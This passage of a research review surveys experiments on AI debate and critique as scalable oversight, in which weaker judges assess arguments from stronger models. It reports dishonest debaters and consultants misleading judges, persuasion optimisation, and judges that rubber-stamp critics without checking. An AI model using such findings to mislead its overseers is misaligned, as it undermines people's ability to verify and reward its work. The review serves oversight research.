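A score of 0 means that the protocol added nothing, and a score of 1 means that the judge did as well as if it had read the story. Debate recovered about 60% of the gap. Its lead over the other protocols on this measure grew with the judge's capability, while consultancy's score fell. A stronger model understands the full story better, which widens the gap in the denominator, and consultancy accuracy did not keep up. The fall therefore doesn't mean that stronger judges did worse in consultancies.

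The protocol gain is only the numerator. Models of any strength should score close to 50% without the story, so this gain must rise if debate accuracy rises. Among these models, debate therefore seems to help stronger judges more against either baseline, as we would expect when the judge's own knowledge hardly matters.

However, the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, also selected the debaters' speeches, so it was judging arguments that a copy of itself had picked as persuasive. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual chat training, to select the speeches instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. Some of its lead over Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore come from using the same model to select and judge the speeches, rather than from greater ability.

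Improving one judge without replacing it avoids part of that problem. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict. In debates, as few as three votes raised its accuracy by about 4 points, removing 19% of its errors. In consultancies, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore grew by roughly 4 points with the same model and debaters. Voting can cancel random errors, but not those a judge makes consistently because a consultant has misled it.

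Pooling six human votes per question raised accuracy in debates from 88% to as much as 98%, but it also raised accuracy in consultancies. So the finding that stronger judges do no better in consultancy seems specific to the models of the time.

Other tests suggest why weak models gain less from debate. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one to six rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. Extra rounds add evidence, but also more material that can confuse a weak judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the judge most likely to change its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which is why the researchers ran every model judgement in both orders. Showing the judge two to four example debates with the correct answers raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points but did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's.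 Weak judges can still improve with training. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched Claude 2.1 after training on 569 samples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, labelled with the right answers.

### More persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants

If debaters become more persuasive, they might fool judges more often. To test this, Khan and colleagues gave each of their 20 debaters an Elo rating, which ranks them by their results against one another, as in chess. The rating counts a debater's wins on both sides of a question, so it measures persuasiveness without using the correct answers. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by selecting each speech from more candidates, or by having them revise drafts that another model had criticised.

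Higher-rated debaters were more persuasive on either side, but they improved more when defending the correct answer. When two copies of the same debater faced each other, the judge was more accurate if the debaters were highly rated. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so selecting for persuasion had more room to improve their defense of false answers. In consultancy, no opponent could respond to those arguments.

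Human judges were also less accurate in debates between two lower-rated debaters, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. These two debaters gave almost the same results with people, although the model judges had rated them far apart, so people and models are persuaded by somewhat different things.

Michael and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range of expert skill. With GPT-4 in the expert roles, their human judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, so debate had no advantage. With skilled human debaters and consultants, accuracy rose to 84% in debates and fell to 74% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in 2023. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled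 judges 40% of the time.

Fleming found that debate can still help without any selection for persuasiveness, in a small replication of Khan and colleagues' experiment for a course project. The "capability gap" between debaters and judge widens if the debaters improve or if the judge gets worse. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, better debaters increased debate's gain over consultancy, while a worse judge reduced it, so the size of the gap is not enough to predict the gain.

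When people judged, the debaters often limited accuracy. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led a person to the wrong answer and labelled the causes, sometimes several for one error. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. Labels for judge mistakes, such as overlooking evidence or reasoning badly, add up to 36%. Since people were wrong in 12% of debates, avoiding all of those mistakes would have raised their accuracy by at most about 4 points with the same transcripts. Human judges were therefore close to the highest accuracy possible with these debaters, while model judges were still far below it.

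It is unclear how far the trend extends. Choosing the best of 32 speeches made GPT-4-Turbo no more persuasive than choosing the best of 16, so the experiments cover only mild optimisation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters had been trained to be honest, and that a model inclined to deceive might behave differently.

### Quotations or arguments

There is strong evidence that the judges may owe their success to the verified quotations and would do as well without the debate around them. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo debaters who could only quote the story, only argue, or do both as usual. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations gave the debater on the wrong side more ways to mislead the judge. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% also said they based their decisions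 mostly on quotations. In a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts helped the workers who served as judges, but arguments did not.

The amount of quoted text cannot explain why judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right more often after debates than after consultancies. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), and their sessions ran for more rounds. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote that evidence without being asked.

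Judges seem to benefit most from having two opponents with conflicting aims choose the evidence. Debaters who can only quote still compete, much like the debaters who revealed pixels in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. Arnesen and colleagues' comparison of debate with double consultancy, which has two consultants but no rebuttal, supports this. On questions they class as easy, judges scored 73.5% with a single consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the scores were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate's total gain over a single consultant is 9 points in both cases, but rebuttal accounts for almost none of it on easy questions and nearly 4 points on hard ones. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no reply, as after two-turn debates.

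The objection therefore holds against the claim that these judges reach the truth because of back-and-forth argument, but not against having two opposing advocates. It also limits how far the results extend. Khan and colleagues concede that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a whole alternative story and the judge could not tell. They expect other subjects to need their own forms of checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

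The benefit of verifying quotations also depends on the judge. With Khan and colleagues' first set of instructions, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. Relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified did not change its accuracy. It began to discount unverified text only after the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress the labels. A judge who ignores the labels gains little from verification, so part of the apparent benefit of quotations comes from the judge's ability to use them.

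### How far the results carry

All these judges and debaters are models from 2023 and early 2024, which current systems far surpass. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped judges on hidden-text tasks, but they used models from the same period. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in training. The model judge scored only 48% without help, which suggests that it was not recalling the answers. A later model might remember the plots, which would defeat the design because the text would no longer be hidden. Unaided accuracy therefore has to be measured again for every new judge.

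Khan and colleagues chose the hidden-text design partly because their other attempts had failed. They tested debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge and nothing hidden, and it did worse than the best single-model method on nine of them. They also had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 debaters on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and it did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that the weaker judge was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

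## Judges who see the same question as the debaters

Khan and colleagues had little success with debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried such debates on a larger scale, with one strong debater and four judges of differing strength.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In six of the nine tasks, the judge sees everything the debaters see. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, MMLU covers academic subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. GSM8KQA uses school arithmetic problems, such as how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at a rate of 8 pages every 20 minutes. The two answers to each problem are short programs, only one of which gives the right result. PrOntoQA consists of artificial logic puzzles, each with a list of premises (for example, that Fae is a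 cat) and two chains of reasoning, one of which contains negated statements. MMMU includes images, which only one of the judges can process.

In the other three tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. These tasks are QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a second version of GPQA, in which the debaters can quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer. One BoolQ debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters accurately quoted the same sentence about the bile duct forming where the cystic duct joins another duct. The dishonest debater argued that this makes the cystic duct part of the bile duct and therefore the same thing, so the judge still had to work out what the sentence meant.

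For most multiple-choice sets, Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. A random wrong answer is often easier to reject than the tempting ones in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which leaves the judge less room to improve. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. For each speech, the same model picked the most persuasive of four drafts.

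Gemma 7B, a small open model, was the worst judge overall and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equal. So the four judges cover only about three levels of strength.

### Debate against answering alone

This table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone. It leaves out the image questions.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Visible-information tasks |
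|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (also the debater) | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was more accurate on the visible-information tasks without a debate. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn anything valuable from the arguments. That would explain why debate didn't help, but not why it lowered accuracy. Accuracy falls only if the arguments also lead the judge to abandon correct answers it could reach on its own, or if its uptake drops below one half.

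Gemma 7B seems to have trouble deciding between opposing arguments. Difficulty reading long texts is unlikely to explain its results, because on the hidden-text tasks every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the whole article. A QuALITY story is several times longer than a debate, which has at most 900 words. Yet Gemma 7B gained nothing when two advocates quoted the relevant parts and disagreed about them. The order of the answers may have added to the problem, since the judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under the other protocols.

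GPT-3.5 is the only judge with a significant gain on the visible-information tasks. The five text tasks have 128 questions each, or 640 in total, and a rough calculation from that total and the p-value suggests a gain of at most about 6 points. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges because both are weaker than the debaters but not hopeless. They conclude that debate helps such judges slightly or not at all.

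Gemini Pro 1.5 lost accuracy when it judged debates between copies of itself. Alone, it was right on about 84% of the visible-information text questions, which in the model means that it knew 68% of the answers and guessed on the other 32%. Its debaters had no knowledge or skill that it lacked, so they could add little on the questions where it guessed. Even if they had raised its accuracy on those questions to 70%, its overall accuracy would have fallen if they had misled it on more than about 9% of the answers it knew. Gemini Pro 1.5 also judged the image questions, where the difference between debate and answering alone was not significant (p = 0.11).

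On the hidden-text tasks, the same judge gained from the same debaters. The judge and debaters were equally capable in both kinds of task, but the judge had far more to learn when it couldn't see the text. This is good evidence that headroom explains much of the difference between the two kinds of task.

### Debate against a consultant

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on the text tasks, whether or not a source was hidden from the judge. Their paper is inconsistent about the image questions. According to the main text, consultancy did significantly worse on these too, but according to an appendix, they were the exception.

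On the text tasks where the judge saw the same information as the debaters, Gemini Pro 1.5 did best answering alone, second best judging debates and worst judging consultancy. Debate therefore appears to help this judge compared with consultancy, but to hurt it compared with answering alone. The theoretical model predicts this pattern when one-sided arguments mislead a knowledgeable judge more than debates do.

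Questioning the consultant can limit the damage. In one session, a consultant told the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, that a program had beaten a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked the consultant to name the program and the player. The consultant eventually named a program, Handtalk, but no player, and the judge rejected the claim. The judge also knew about AlphaGo's much later victory, which gave it a reason to doubt the claim.

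Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy separately for each judge. These comparisons show that debate beats consultancy, but not whether its lead grows or shrinks as judges get stronger.

### When the AI chooses its side

Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat, because the AI argues for the answer it would choose. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-information text questions and 71% of the image questions. Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate as a counterpart to open consultancy. One debater, the protagonist, defends the model's own choice, and the opponent defends the other answer. For both protocols, they reused existing transcripts. In open debate, they labelled as protagonist the debater who had argued for the model's choice.

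In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the protagonist's wrong answers, but also a few more of its right ones.

Whether this trade raises overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on 84% of questions, the judge has to catch 5.25 percentage points more of the wrong choices to make up for each extra percentage point of right choices it rejects. The ratio is 7.3 at 88% and 2.4 at 71%, so debate can help more when the AI is wrong more often.

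On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, weaker judges did worse in open debate, while the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, did about equally well under both protocols. Debate and judge strength therefore look like complements on these tasks, since debate compares better with open consultancy when the judge is stronger. This is likely because a weak judge gains a lot by trusting a better-informed consultant, and an opponent undermines that trust, whereas Gemini Pro 1.5 gains nothing by trusting a copy of itself.

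Average accuracy may be the wrong test if developers use the verdicts to train the AI. A judge who accepts the AI's wrong answers rewards its mistakes, so Kenton and colleagues consider it most important that a weak judge notices those mistakes. By that standard, open debate does better with weak judges too, even where their average accuracy is lower. Kenton and colleagues suggest another version in which both debaters choose which answer to defend, even if they choose the same one, which might avoid some of the lost accuracy.

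### Correct objections that the judge ignored

To find out why debates fail, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, reached the wrong verdict, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In the PrOntoQA logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 failures came from the judge's logical errors, and the other came from poor debating by the honest side. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not act on it.

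These failures are a serious problem for the theory of debate. The judge can see all the premises of a puzzle, and once the honest debater has pointed to the faulty step, the judge only has to check that step. Irving and colleagues designed debate to reduce the judge's work to small checks like this. In most of the mistaken verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiment with people, the honest debater had failed to quote the right passage, which a better debater could fix. A better debater can do much less for a judge who reads a correct refutation and still sides with the opponent.

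The errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six cases the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited the assigned answer. In two others, the honest debater argued badly. The judge was inattentive in two cases and made a logical error in one. The last case required outside information that the judge could not check. Clearer questions would have prevented more of these errors than a stronger judge would.

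Low uptake is the natural explanation for the failures on the logic puzzles, but misdirection may explain some of them. On the visible-information text tasks as a whole, Gemini Pro 1.5 was more accurate alone than after a debate, so it might have solved some of these puzzles without one. The analysis also covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a correct objection changed the judge's mind.

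Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, and accuracy either fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that weaker judges then follow their own reasoning and disregard the debaters' better reasoning. Showing judges six worked examples did not help significantly either, and neither did holding three rounds instead of one. More rounds may matter under other conditions, since in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) an extra rebuttal during training helped a deliberately weakened judge, but not a standard one.

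### Does the gain really rise and fall?

On the visible-information text tasks, debate harmed the weakest and strongest judges and gave the middle two a small benefit or none. This fits a benefit that rises with judge strength and then falls, but the evidence for both the rise and the fall is weak.

The evidence for the peak depends on GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037. Testing four judges gives four chances of a lucky result, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. GPT-3.5 is also about as good a judge as Gemini Pro 1.0, so any difference between their gains can't be due to strength. The developer might matter, since GPT-3.5 is the only one of the four judges that Google did not make. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemini judges favour arguments from their own model family.

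The fall comes entirely from the case where the same model was both judge and debater, so the lack of a capability gap could explain it as well as the judge's strength could. Kenton and colleagues say this case reveals little about scalable oversight. Without that case, the remaining results suggest only that debate does harm when the judge is below some minimum strength.

They also varied the debaters, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5, using a single opening speech per side. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy on tasks where the source text was hidden from it, but made little difference on text tasks where it saw the same information as the debaters. The pattern was somewhat similar with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. A judge who cannot see the source depends on the debaters for the facts, so their skill matters more.

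Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, got much the same results on 100 school arithmetic questions with four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

### Judges trained on debates

In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges who saw a debate mostly did no better than judges who answered the question directly. The researchers suggest that debate might help if judges were trained on debates, which ordinary training rarely includes.

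Charlie George tests this idea in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another model picked the most plausible wrong answer to each. Each judge was trained on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. The baseline was a copy of the same judge trained on the same questions and answers without the debates, which controls for anything the judge might have learned from the questions alone.

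| Judge | Alone | With GPT-4o debaters | Gain in points | With its own model as debaters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.15% | 3.95 | 69.75% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 6.25 | 77.65% | 4.65 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | 3.05 | 82.85% | 3.05 |

With GPT-4o as debater, the gain again rises and then falls as judges get stronger. The share of errors removed follows the same pattern, at 13%, 23% and 15%, so the fall is not fully explained by stronger judges having fewer errors to remove. However, each accuracy comes from 1,000 questions, and the differences between the gains are about as large as their typical error of nearly 3 points. The gain with GPT-4o as judge is not statistically significant. When the debaters chose each speech from four drafts, the two weaker judges gained almost the same amount, 6 and 6.75 points.

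The last two columns help to separate judge strength from the capability gap between judge and debaters. With debaters no more able than itself, GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o mini gained about three quarters as much as it did with GPT-4o debaters. Both judges gained more when the debaters were stronger than they were. These results suggest that a judge needs some level of ability, above GPT-3.5's, to benefit from debaters like itself.

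Training seems to matter a lot. GPT-3.5 without debate training did not beat the baseline with any of the debaters, although the baseline was hard to beat because its judge had trained on the questions. Training on debaters of very different skill also failed, perhaps because the judge learned to ignore the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 lost accuracy when it judged copies of itself without training, but GPT-4o did not after it was trained. Lack of training may therefore partly explain why the strongest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study lost accuracy, even if a strong judge has less to gain from debate.

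### Newer judges without training

Before GPT-5 came out, Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, proposed having GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-5 debaters, with nothing hidden from the judge, on tasks where GPT-5 was much more accurate than GPT-4 when each answered alone. If GPT-4 did no better as a judge than when it answered alone, Valentine would count that as evidence against debate.

Carro and colleagues came close to this when they had GPT-4o judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.8%, not a significant difference. But it already answered most of the questions correctly, so debate could have raised its accuracy by at most 14 points.

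Their other results are hard to fit to a single relationship between a judge's strength and how much debate helps. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started at about the same accuracy as GPT-4o, but after the same kind of debate Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 6 points and GPT-5.2 gained almost as many. Judges with similar unaided accuracy can evidently differ a lot in how they handle arguments. There is clearer evidence that judges need some minimum capability to benefit from debate. All three small open models lost accuracy, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, also reports that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability.

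## When the critic knows more than the judge, and the judge checks

Elasky and colleagues let the AIs choose which answer to defend, whereas most debate experiments assign each AI an answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and neither sees the other's speech until the round is over. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, reads the whole exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. The critic loses if it objects to a solution that the judge accepts, which discourages it from inventing faults.

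The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution for two rounds without a critic. Two shorter versions have no speeches. In one, the judge sees only the problem and the solution, and in the other it also sees the critic's opening verdict and reasons.

AI critics predate this design. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics that caught more bugs than paid code reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Elasky and colleagues test whether a critic can help a weak AI judge give a stronger model the right reward.

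The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where a correct program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. The judge can see everything except the tests and the target grids, which the debaters can't see either.

### How macro-F1 scores a judge

Elasky and colleagues grade judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for approvals and a score for rejections. The score for approvals is twice the number of correct solutions approved, divided by the sum of the number of approvals and the number of correct solutions. The score for rejections is calculated the same way, using rejections and wrong solutions.

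Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves 65 of those and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The approval score is 2 × 65 / (85 + 70), or 0.84. The rejection score is 2 × 10 / (15 + 30), or 0.44, so macro-F1 is 0.64. If a critic then persuades the judge to reject 10 more wrong solutions, macro-F1 rises by 17 points to 0.81, although accuracy rises by only 10, from 75% to 85%.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges approve fewer solutions after a debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that for Qwen3.5-35B, the judge in their main coding experiment, random verdicts with the same approval rates would raise the score by only about 1 point. They also published the gains in accuracy, which are smaller but follow the same pattern.

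In this table, the number before B in a Qwen or gpt-oss name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Gains are in points over open consultancy.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge's unaided solve rate | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.652 | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.590 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
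| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.520 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.288 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.125 | 14.0 | 10.8 |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two are not, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points of macro-F1.

The judge's ability to solve the problems does not explain which judges gain. Gemini 3 Flash solves an eighth of the puzzles and gains as much as Qwen3.5-35B, which solves about two thirds of the programming problems. gpt-oss-20B has a solve rate close to Qwen3.5-35B's but gains almost nothing. However, the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so solve rates on the two are not really comparable. Among the three coding judges, the gain rises with the solve rate. The results rule out a single minimum solve rate for all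 tasks, but each task could still have its own minimum.

### The critic's margin over the judge

Elasky and colleagues find that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They compare the critic's agree-or-disagree verdicts with the verdicts the judge gives when it sees only the solution. All scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the critics' scores are calculated from their published error rates.

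| Judge | Judge with the solution only | Critic | Critic's margin | Judge's gain from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 85.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.8 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 74.1 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 73.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 73.1 | −5.8 | −1.6 |

The gains follow the margins closely. Some of this agreement arises because the judge's own score is subtracted in both columns, so chance error in that score moves both the same way. But that error is typically about 2 points for the coding judges and 4 or 5 for the puzzle judges, too small to explain the whole pattern.

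For debate to help, the critic has to be better than the particular judge it is paired with. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are. The debater model was better at checking in all five pairings, but debate had no effect in two of them.

Of the three coding judges, Qwen3.5-35B was the best at solving problems but the worst at grading solutions. Shown only the solution, it rejected about a third of the wrong ones, while Qwen3-4B rejected about two thirds. But Qwen3-4B was grading a weaker proposer, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot, and it also rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise finds that models catch fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. A judge's strength in this kind of debate therefore depends on whose work it is grading.

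### Whether the judge checks the critique

According to Elasky and colleagues, the judge must also treat the critique as a claim to check. In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program ruled out *s* as too small only if it was below *n*. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1. The judge worked through this bound, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

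gpt-oss-20B failed at a similar check. The critic warned that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, where the right answer is 1. The program prints 4. The judge wrote a table stating that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, though the code contains no such rule. It dismissed the critic's objection with 99% confidence.

An AI reviewer, Claude Opus, read samples of transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. For each one, it recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself, for example by tracing the code or building a counterexample.

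| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking and summarised what the debaters had said. No person has verified the reviewer's labels, and one of the judges it assessed belongs to its own model family. Still, the fall in checking from 67% to 16% is too large to be sampling error.

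It is much less certain that checking caused the gains. The three judges that benefited scored within 3 points of their critics, which would also happen if they had simply copied the critics. In their June 2026 rewrite of the results, Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check. That seems too strong for Qwen3.5-35B on the programming problems. Its recall, a measure of how many solutions it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0. The lower figure may also partly reflect difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

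gpt-oss-20B complicates the account further. It checked far less after a debate, but its score barely changed and stayed about 6 points above its critic's. Since this critic was a worse grader than the judge, there was little to gain even from careful checking. Both judges that stopped checking also had critics with no real margin over them, so the margin alone could explain all five results. Testing whether checking matters separately would take a pairing in which the critic is clearly better and the judge doesn't check.

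### What happens when the judge gets stronger

A stronger judge grades more accurately alone, which reduces the critic's advantage over it. But it may also be more likely to check a critique properly, so how much it gains from the critique could rise or fall. Elasky and colleagues tested this by giving the Qwen3.5-122B coding debates, with the same solutions and speeches, to a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself.

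| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate and judge strength are clearly substitutes here. The stronger judge does much better than the weaker one with a consultant but no better with a debate, so the gain from debate shrinks by 10.7 points under the original instructions and 5.4 points under the simpler ones. Under the simpler instructions, the stronger judge's gain from debate is not statistically significant.

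This may be because one critique had already brought Qwen3.5-35B to within a point of its critic under the original instructions. That left little room to make better use of the critique, so the stronger judge mainly reduced the need for one. However, the stronger judge is the same model as the debaters, so there is no capability gap between them. A judge between the two models in size would be a more useful test.

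The judge's instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of judge. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own, which sometimes led Qwen3.5-35B to invent bugs. It rejected one correct program, claiming that it overwrote the last item in a list, although the line before prevents that. Simpler instructions raised its consultancy score by about 8 points and its debate score by only 1.4. So about half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that had made the judge worse at grading without a critic. But gpt-oss-20B scored lower in every format with the simpler instructions, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

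Among weak judges, debate may instead help more as the judge improves, since a judge that can't follow a critique gains nothing from a better one. Elasky and colleagues tried to test this by replacing Qwen3-4B with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, but the new judge got stuck repeating itself so often that they did not report its scores.

An earlier study, reported by Elasky and Nakasako in February 2026, used only weak judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. Judges generally did at least as well when they saw the solutions without any speeches. In one set of coding debates, where two proposers each defended their own program, GPT-5-nano approved 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw no speeches. When both programs were wrong, the judge tended to conclude that one of them must be right. The group later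 attributed the increase mainly to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests in the benchmark, which could mark a reasonable program as wrong, so these results are weak evidence that debate needs a judge of some minimum strength to help.

Improving the debaters could also change the critic's margin. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. That would help preserve the margin. But *Variation in Verification* found that the benefits of a strong checker, GPT-4o, and a much weaker one converged as the answering model improved, because neither helped much. The margin could therefore disappear either because the judge catches up or because the critic can no longer find the mistakes.

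### One critique against a longer debate

The critic's opening speech provides almost all of the benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems, and their scores did not differ significantly. Only Qwen3-4B changed its verdict often. The later speeches switched 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, without improving its score.

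On the programming problems, one critique by Qwen3.5-122B and the judge's verdict cost about 2 cents, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. In *MADRAG* (2026), a study of AI essay scoring, the judge was much more reliable after one argument and reply than after two rounds. A longer debate may still be worth the cost in training, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found with a weakened judge.

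A critique also adds another model's work, so the extra computation might explain the gain. To test this, Elasky and colleagues ran a form of double consultancy on the two Qwen coding pairings. Two consultants each solved the problem and defended their solution without seeing the other's, and the judge graded both solutions. In the usual double consultancy, the consultants argue for opposing answers.

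The reported differences compare two consultants with one, not with a debate. For Qwen3.5-35B, the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7, which was not significant. The same judge reached 83.3 after a debate, so extra computation of this kind explains little of its gain. For Qwen3-4B, the second consultant lowered the score significantly, from 69.4 to 63.8. Debate did not help this judge, so the result cannot explain why debate works, but it does suggest that more one-sided argument can harm a weak judge. Elasky and colleagues call the control preliminary and did not run it on the puzzles, where two of the three large gains occurred.

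### Fewer wrong solutions approved

Compared with consultancy, debate helps mainly by making judges reject more wrong solutions. The share of all solutions that were wrong but approved fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. None of the three rejected more correct solutions under debate. If the verdicts are used as rewards, approving wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce.

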